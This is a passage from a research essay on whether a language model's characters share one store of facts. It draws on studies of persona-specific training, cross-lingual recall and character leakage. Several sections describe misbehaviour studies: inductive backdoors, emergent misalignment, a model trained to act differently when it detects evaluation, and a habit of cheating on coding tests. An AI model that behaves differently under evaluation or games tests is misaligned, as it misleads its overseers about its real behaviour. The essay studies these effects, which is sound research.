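W′kₚ = Wkₚ + [(k·kₚ) / (k·k)] (v − Wk).

The fraction in square brackets is the share of the edit that applies under the new persona. If it is 0.4, only 40% of the change applies, and the model may well give the old answer under that persona, even though there is only one matrix with one record in it. Researchers should therefore measure the keys under each persona before concluding that an edit missed a second store. Slocum and colleagues' main tests did not include edits under different personas.

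### When the model changes character

Training can change a model's answers on topics the training data didn't cover. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on outdated bird names, and it began to answer as if it were the 19th century. According to Marks and colleagues, the model said that the United States has 38 states, which was true from 1876 to 1889.

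The training text contained bird names and no count of the states, so the number must have come from what the model already knew about the period. Marks and colleagues explain the result as a change of character. Someone who uses those names probably lives in the 19th century, so training makes the assistant more like such a person. If so, the model's knowledge of the modern United States could be unchanged. Alternatively, training may have made old information more prominent for every character. Asking the retrained model to play a present-day nurse, an airline pilot and a Roman senator would help decide between these explanations. If the nurse and the pilot say there are 50 states, that would support the first explanation, while an answer of 38 would support the second.

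Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, made it possible to study such effects in bulk by automating the search for ordinary-looking training data with unexpected effects. One of the eight effects they searched for was a 19th-century persona. They found datasets of about 150 questions and answers by fine-tuning a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, then tried them on five other models from the Qwen and Llama families. Of the datasets that induced the 19th-century persona in the first model, 85% also induced it in all five others, compared with 55% for datasets that induced advice favouring drunk driving.

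The bird-name result was therefore not isolated, and models of different sizes and families often infer the same character from the same kind of data. This agrees with Lu and colleagues' finding that personas are arranged similarly in separate models. Neither finding shows whether the characters inside each model share beliefs. The effects were often modest, and some failed to appear when the researchers repeated the training, which Betley and colleagues had also seen. Most of the datasets induced more than one of the eight behaviours, so a single change of character may not explain all their effects.

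Emergent misalignment raises the same question, and whether it occurs depends on the context of training. Marks and colleagues describe experiments in which the user explicitly asked for insecure code in the training examples, and the model did not become broadly misaligned. The code was nearly the same as in the original experiments, but because the user had requested it, it was no longer evidence of the writer's character. By analogy, if a prompt announces that the next speaker is Ptolemy, the model can learn what he believed about astronomy without changing its own beliefs. A taught fact therefore tests the common store best when the model can't attribute the fact to something particular about the speaker.

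Models can also learn how to play a character from descriptions of it. Marks and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. Similarly, in 2025 Hua and colleagues trained a Llama Nemotron model on documents that described it as adding type hints (notes on the kind of data a program uses) to its Python code only during evaluations. The model then added type hints when it had direct or indirect evidence that someone was evaluating it.

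In both cases, a character's behaviour reflected information from descriptions, so at least some personas draw on what the model has learned by reading. The German replies could come from a fact about Pangolin in a shared store, or from a habit triggered by the name "Pangolin". If an unrelated persona, such as a French chef, can say in English which language Pangolin uses and guess that Pangolin would suit a customer in Vienna, the model has the fact in a form that other characters can use.

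### Whether the source matters

A model may learn more from some speakers than from others, which would make transfer between personas uneven even if they shared a single store. In 2023, Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggested that language models learn during training to trust documents that look reliable. Slocum and colleagues tested this with their implanted facts. They rewrote the documents to make the people and institutions in them famous, invented or absent, but this made little difference to whether the model believed the fact. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic.

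The source of a belief seems to matter more when speakers disagree. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes training GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories in which some characters argue for putting future generations first and others for helping people alive today. The two groups differed consistently in only one other way, a detail linking each character to a university, such as a Yale sweatshirt or a Wichita State cup. The trained assistant favoured the future in 54.8% of its answers to open questions when the future-focused characters had the elite universities, 21.1% when the present-focused characters had them, and 27.5% when the universities were random.

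In a second test, the model chose between charities, and most of the change in its choices was unrelated to universities. The original model chose the future-focused charity 16.3% of the time, and random assignment alone raised this to 69.2%. The experiment also concerned moral priorities, which aren't facts that a model can check against the rest of its knowledge.

The difference from Slocum and colleagues' result makes sense for a learner with a single store of beliefs. Such a learner has little reason to consider who wrote what when every document agrees about the cake, but it has to weigh the sources when two groups of them disagree. A low transfer ratio from a pirate to the assistant could therefore just mean that the model discounts what pirates say. Teaching one invented fact through the pirate and a comparable one through the geologist, then swapping the facts in a second model, would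 show how much weight the model gives each source.

### Habits taught under one persona

The experiments closest to the full design teach habits instead of facts. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned models under one system prompt and tested them under others. They used 15 prompts, four habits and two models, which gave 120 fine-tuned models. The habits were mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, flattering the user and cheating on coding tests. They scored how narrowly a habit spread as

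Δ = (rate under the training prompt) − (average rate under the other prompts).

Habits learned under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely to other prompts, while habits learned under some other prompts mostly appeared only under the prompt used in training. Before training, the researchers had measured how far each prompt moved the model's activations from their default. The further a prompt moved them, the narrower the spread tended to be, with an average correlation of 0.72 for a Qwen model and 0.59 for a Llama model.

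They then tested whether closeness to the default causes the spread. They first trained a model to respond under a playful prompt as it did by default, then taught it a habit under that prompt. The narrowness score fell from 26.0 points to 5.6 for flattery and from 18.5 to about zero for cheating, but only from 61.9 to 51.3 for goblins. Matching the playful prompt to three other characters had smaller effects in the same direction, so some of the change may come from the extra training itself.

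Zhao and colleagues propose that a default persona influences all the others, so training that changes it affects them all. Facts might spread differently. If the characters share a common store of facts, a fact should spread from any credible, well-informed character, however far that character is from the default. If invented facts showed the same gradient as goblins, that would be evidence against a simple common store.

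OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a real case in which the company unknowingly rewarded metaphors about goblins and similar creatures while training ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. The rewards applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but during training the mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. Even so, the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so goblins came up about 78 times as often there as elsewhere. OpenAI notes that it reused some of the model's outputs as training data, so the habit may have spread to other personalities partly through those new examples.

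A habit taught to one character doesn't always spread to others. Nief and colleagues found that a model can mention wolves almost every time under one name and hardly ever under another. *Story Imprinting* shows this more clearly. The researchers trained Kimi-K2.6 on 8,000 stories, half with a helpful character and half with a dismissive one. In the stories, when someone told them not to do something, helpful characters started talking about bees and dismissive ones about crows. The researchers also trained models with the insects and birds swapped. After training, the ordinary assistant showed the helpful character's quirk in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%. When a system prompt made the assistant dismissive, the pattern reversed.

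One model had learned both quirks and used whichever suited its current persona. Separate storage could explain this, but so could a single world model which records that helpful people talk about bees and dismissive people talk about crows. Every character could have access to that fact and still act out only its own part. We should expect personas to differ in quirks, styles and tastes because these belong to a speaker, whereas the existence of a lake in a valley doesn't depend on who is speaking.

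### The same test with facts

As of December 2026, no published experiment seems to have taught a model an ordinary fact in one character's voice and then questioned unrelated characters, although a less prominent one may exist. Sturgeon and colleagues came close by training models to speak as historical figures, but they kept the figure's system prompt during testing, so the results can't show whether the training also affected other characters.

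Researchers could remove the Darwin prompt from a character-trained model and ask the ordinary assistant whether an aether carries light. If it said yes, they could ask its name and the year, then have the model play a present-day physicist and a pirate and ask each about the aether. If the assistant answers as someone living in Victorian England, its character has changed. A physicist who accepts the aether but still knows about lasers and satellites would be better evidence that the world model shared by the characters has changed.

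Aether is a difficult choice, because the model has already learned that it doesn't exist and that Darwin's contemporaries thought it did. An invented observation would work better. In many different letters and notebook entries, Darwin could describe a flightless beetle from an island that appears nowhere else in the training data. The variety helps a model to reason from what it learns, and a modern biologist has no reason to doubt Darwin's account. If the model uses the beetle to work out which birds could live on the island when it plays that biologist, the information has passed from one persona to the other. If it shows no knowledge of the beetle as the biologist but can still recite Darwin's notes as Darwin, the two personas don't share that knowledge.

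## Consistency of answers across characters, wordings and languages

The companies behind the strongest models rarely let outsiders probe or edit the weights, but anyone can ask those models questions. If a model has a single set of beliefs about the world, its answers should be consistent with each other however someone asks, unless the character it is playing has a reason to answer differently.

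Agreement on correct answers is weak evidence for a single store of facts, because two accurate stores would also agree. Suppose a store has a 90% chance of containing the right date for the Battle of Agincourt, 1415. If a model's pirate and assistant characters use one store, there is a 90% chance that both give the right date. If they use two independent stores, the chance is 81%. A shared correct answer is therefore only about 1.1 times as likely with one store as with two.

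A shared mistake can be much stronger evidence of a single store than a shared correct answer. Suppose that a store has a 1% chance of containing one particular wrong date, 1451. If both characters use one store, they both say 1451 in 1% of cases, which is 100 times as often as the 0.01% expected if they use two independent stores.

This assumes that the two stores pick up their errors independently. If a popular website gives the date as 1451, each store might have a 50% chance of containing the error, in which case the ratio falls from 100 to 2. A researcher therefore has to know how often separate stores contain the same error. Comparing different language models can provide an estimate, because they certainly don't share a store.

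### How often different models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, pairs agreed on average 60% of the time, compared with 33% for choosing at random among three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random. More accurate models agreed more often on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

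This is evidence from answers alone that capable models are becoming more alike. Kim and colleagues suggest that similar internal representations might explain it, and cite Jha and colleagues' work on translating embeddings. Overlapping training text could also explain it, and so could the questions, since test writers try to make the wrong options tempting. On a test in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that seemingly idiosyncratic errors in everyday reasoning recur across many models. An error that looks odd to a researcher may therefore be common, and researchers can check by asking other models the same question.

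Suppose, as an invented example, that two personas of one model choose the same wrong option on 80% of the questions that both get wrong, and that two different models do so on 60%. Only the extra 20 points bear on whether the model has a single world model, because separate stores could account for the rest. To turn the excess into a rough estimate, let s be the share of these questions on which the personas read the same record and so must agree. If they otherwise agree as often as different models do, then

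s + 0.6(1 − s) = 0.8,

which gives s = 0.5. On a test where different models agree on 87% of their shared failures, as in Colombian law, 80% agreement between personas would be no evidence for a common store at all.

Even 60% may be too low a baseline, because two personas of one model have the same architecture and training text, and probably the same guessing habits. On the Hugging Face data, models with the same base architecture agreed on about 8 points more of their errors, after Kim and colleagues controlled for other factors. Two Llama models on HELM agreed on 97% of their errors because of their shared history: developers apparently built one from the language model behind the other. Yet the two have separate weights, so editing a fact in one would leave the other unchanged. Two stores inside one network could share mistakes for the same reason. A fairer baseline would come from two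 models trained on the same text from different random starting points.

The comparison also needs an upper limit, because the same persona doesn't always give the same answer. Repeating a question makes little difference. In *Wavering Oracles* (2026), three small models were asked each question three times, and each model gave the same answer every time to more than 99% of questions. Changing the prompt matters much more. *Persona Non Grata* (Guerra-Solano and Li, 2026) tested five models with 41 personas and 48 settings, which varied the wording of the persona, the format of the question and how randomly the model chose its words. For a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, on average only 47% of the questions that a persona got right in at least one setting were right in all 48. A low figure is unsurprising, since a wrong answer in any one setting is enough to exclude a question. But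 a researcher who changes the format along with the persona could easily mistake the effect of one for that of the other.

Open-ended questions may be a better test, since they have no tempting options that push models towards the same mistake. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for errors that a model repeated in its default answer and in all 15 random samples. Among the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made such an error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one on only 9.6%. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 60% on HELM, because it includes questions that Llama answered correctly. Still, if one model kept making the same mistake both as a pirate and as an assistant, and other models rarely made it, that would be fairly strong evidence that the two personas' answers had a common source. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published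 a measurement of how often two personas of one model give the same wrong answer.

### One model, different kinds of question

Mistakes can also show whether a model's answers are consistent when it isn't playing different characters. Wolfram and Schein tested this on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs* (2025). The model made the same mistakes regardless of the prompt's exact phrasing or language, but it often gave inconsistent answers to substantially different prompts that relied on the same information. They conclude that its responses may not reflect "a single universal world model".

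A model might say in both English and French that the Battle of Agincourt took place in 1451. If asked how old Joan of Arc was at the time, it might reply that she was a small child. She was a small child in 1415, the correct date, but by 1451 she had been dead for twenty years. Giving the same wrong date in both languages suggests that the model has a stable record of it, but the answer about Joan suggests that the model also has the correct date or something that implies it.

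Contradictions like this could come from two conflicting records, or from one record that the model fails to retrieve for some questions. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) show in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that the second kind of failure is common. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage that led up to it, and as known if the model could answer four questions about it. Two of the four questions were reversed, for example asking who played their first gig at the Boardwalk club instead of where Oasis played theirs.

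GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, but couldn't recall 25 to 33% without step-by-step reasoning. Models found reverse questions harder to answer than direct ones, but picked the correct answers equally well for both in multiple-choice form. Reasoning before answering recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that models had stored but couldn't recall directly. The definitions somewhat exaggerate the gap between stored and known facts, because a fact counts as stored if the model succeeds on either of two tasks, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly.

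Failed recall explains missing answers better than it explains contradictory ones. A model that can't reach the date of Agincourt may guess, however, and if it guesses the same way every time, the guess looks like a belief. A researcher could therefore let the model reason at length before it answers. If the contradiction disappears, the model probably had trouble reaching a record. If the model defends 1451 in one conversation and 1415 in another, two records become more likely. (It would be better to see the model use each date in further reasoning, since Sturgeon and colleagues' misaligned models also defended falsehoods that their probe hardly marked as true.)

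### When a character gets more answers wrong

Telling a model to play a character can lower its scores on tests of knowledge. In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT-3.5 questions from 24 tests, on subjects from law to chemistry, under 19 personas that varied in race, gender, religion, disability and politics. In one prompt, they instructed the model that its answers "should closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona". The model scored 33% lower on average when playing a physically disabled person than when playing an able-bodied person, even though it rejected the stereotype when asked about it directly.

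In this case, the model seems to have been capable of answering many of the questions it got wrong. When it answered as a physically disabled person, 58% of its errors were refusals, with reasons such as being unable to do mathematical calculations. The weights were the same under both personas, so the information for many of these answers must have been in the network. When Gupta and colleagues changed the persona to a physically disabled historian for history questions, or a physically disabled lawyer for legal ones, the gap shrank considerably.

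Refusals made up less than 11% of the errors for personas defined by politics, race or gender. On college mathematics questions that the model attempted both as an Obama supporter and as a Trump supporter, it still scored 39% lower as a Trump supporter. Mathematics depends heavily on reasoning, so the lower score may reflect less careful work rather than different beliefs.

When a model answers factual questions less accurately in character, the pattern of its wrong answers can help explain why. On questions with four options, a model with no access to the facts in that role would guess and score about 25%. A score near zero would suggest that it can identify the right answers and avoids them, or that it has different beliefs in that role. A model with different beliefs should keep choosing the same wrong answers and use them in related reasoning. Avoiding the right answers wouldn't necessarily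 produce either pattern, though a habit of preferring one option could make the answers look consistent.

Later research makes it less likely that a drop in score reflects a separate store of knowledge. According to Guerra-Solano and Li, earlier studies, including one by Zheng and colleagues (2024), show that personas have unpredictable effects. In their own experiment, the personas with the best and worst overall scores changed when they changed the prompt format and the randomness of the answers. Personas with relevant expertise, such as a biologist answering biology questions, were no more stable than others. If a biologist and a lawyer drew on separate stores, we would expect each to do best in their own field, whatever the prompt format. However, the models had at most 14 billion parameters, and larger ones may play experts more consistently.

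A model's claim not to know something is also poor evidence of ignorance. *Who's Asking?* (2025) studied what happens when the *user* has a persona, such as a retiree asking about Parkinson's disease. In 868 of 2,000 sampled cases where the persona changed whether the answer was correct, the model claimed not to know something that it had answered without the persona. In another 229, it explicitly withheld the information. The model wasn't playing a different character, so these claims of ignorance can't come from a character's separate store of knowledge.

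The opposite failure, in which a character knows too much, is more informative. *CHARM* (2026) tests for this. In one example, a model plays Shakespeare and is asked whether he knows Beth Harmon, the fictional chess player. The model may correctly say that he doesn't, but then pick the right name from a list when asked who taught her chess. If this happened more often than chance, it would show that the Shakespeare character can use information that the model can identify as unknown to Shakespeare.

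*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) measured similar leaks of information given in the prompt. In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse, and a character who knows no Spanish overhears them. Each of the 480 scenes has a twin with a different hidden object and place, so Zhang could subtract the rate at which characters named the twin's details by luck. Across 11 models with public weights, characters repeated speech they couldn't understand 67 percentage points more often than guessing would explain. The figure was similar (68 points) when the model had correctly stated, in a separate test, that the character couldn't understand.

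Most of the leading commercial models rarely leaked. GPT-6 Sol stayed within 1 point of the guessing rate in all four main tests, although it could translate the foreign speech. So a character's silence doesn't show that the information is unavailable. Compliance could depend on small details. When Zhang changed only the layout of the scene description, Gemma 4 31B went from 0 to 62 points for speech that the character couldn't hear.

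The hidden facts were in the prompt for every character's answer, so these results show that characters can easily draw on a common context, but not that they share long-term storage.

### Carrying facts from one language to another

Role-play gives a model reasons to withhold information, while a change of language usually doesn't. If a model has a single store of facts that it can access from any language, it should be able to recall in Korean a fact it can recall in German. In *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) tested this with facts from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages, such as an article about Tobias Meister, who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German. They translated 384 questions into the other 11 languages and measured how often a model that answered correctly in the original language also did so in another.

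GPT-4o carried over 67% of the facts it knew in one language to another, and Gemini 2.0 Pro carried over 65%. Gemini's share was lowest from Portuguese to Japanese (23.5%) and highest from German to Indonesian (100%), and it was generally higher between languages with the same script. Larger Qwen models knew more facts, but above 14 billion parameters, a fivefold increase in size raised the share they carried over by only about 7 percentage points.

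Goldman and colleagues also added hints to the prompt for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a smaller model.

| Hint | Share of known facts carried over |
|---|---|
| None | 62% |
| Use knowledge from other languages | 64% |
| The name of the original language | 70% |
| The title of the original article | 76% |
| The relevant passage in the original language | 96% |

The last row shows that the model can read a passage in one language and answer from it in another almost perfectly, so it must represent much of the meaning in a form it can use in both languages. Its main difficulty is retrieving the fact from memory. Naming the original language helped, so some of the facts that seemed to be missing were in the weights. The result for titles is harder to interpret because a title can give away the answer, as "Tobias Meister" does for the question about Brad Pitt.

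Newer models have the same difficulty. According to *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026), accuracy was 13% lower when the two languages had different scripts. Teaching a model to reason about the possible spellings of a name in another script significantly reduced the gap. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026), Diskind, Trainin and colleagues also improved recall by prompting models across several languages. In these cases, the models seem to store the facts but have trouble retrieving them from the wording of the question.

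Consistent answers don't guarantee that a model draws on one shared store of facts. According to *Skill Issue* (2026), research by Ifergan, Qi and others often finds that facts which seem consistent across languages are stored twice rather than shared.

### Two copies of English in one network

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, created separate stores under controlled conditions. They trained models from scratch on text in two languages and added invented facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. They varied how many times each fact appeared in each language, then fitted the equation

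accuracy in A = α + β_A N_A + β_B N_B,

where N_A and N_B are the numbers of appearances in languages A and B. The ratio β_B/β_A measures how much one appearance in B helps a model answer in A, compared with one appearance in A. It plays the same role as the transfer ratio between personas. If ten appearances in Arabic help the model answer in English as much as one appearance in English, the ratio is 10%.

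The ratio for English and Arabic, averaged over both directions, was 0.9% in a model with 360 million parameters and 5.9% in one with 7 billion. To find out why, Gaber and colleagues trained models on two copies of English. They gave every token a second ID number, so the network had no initial indication that "Paris" in one copy was the same word as "Paris" in the other. The ratio was then about zero at both sizes, even though the two copies had identical grammar and vocabulary.

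The two sets of token vectors had similar structures, and a linear map could largely align them, but matching tokens did not have similar vectors. The same network learned the same language twice and kept the facts separate, which is close to a real example of the duplicate stores described earlier. Gaber and colleagues say the result challenges the assumption that systems trained on several kinds of data will naturally generalise across parallel representations of the same concepts. They cite Huh and colleagues for this assumption.

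In earlier studies, Conneau, Artetxe and others found that structure common to several languages emerges without shared tokens, and Li and others concluded in 2024 that alignment between languages emerges spontaneously in larger models. Gaber and colleagues accept that the structure emerges, but find that facts learned in one language don't necessarily become available in another. Similar features for two languages inside a model are therefore weak evidence that it can use everything it learned in one when it answers in the other.

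Personas that speak the same language don't face this barrier, because a pirate and an assistant use the same token for "Paris". When Gaber and colleagues made half of each token's vector common to both copies of English, the ratio rose to 82.7%, and it approached 100% as the vectors became identical. This gives some reason to expect facts to carry over far more readily between personas than between languages. A weaker barrier may remain where personas use different names for the same thing, such as Constantinople and Istanbul.

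However, a model has a reason to keep separate records for different characters that it doesn't have for different languages. It rarely needs to change the date of a battle when it switches from English to French, but to predict what a medieval astronomer would say, it has to deny that the Earth moves. Failing to carry a fact over from one character to another may therefore be good role-play, whereas between languages it is usually just an error.

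Training text also keeps languages more separate than speakers, since most documents are in one language, whereas novels and forum threads have many speakers discussing the same things. This could help a network connect what different speakers know, though mixing may not be enough. When Gaber and colleagues swapped some words for their translations within documents, the ratio for English and Arabic rose only to 2.2%.
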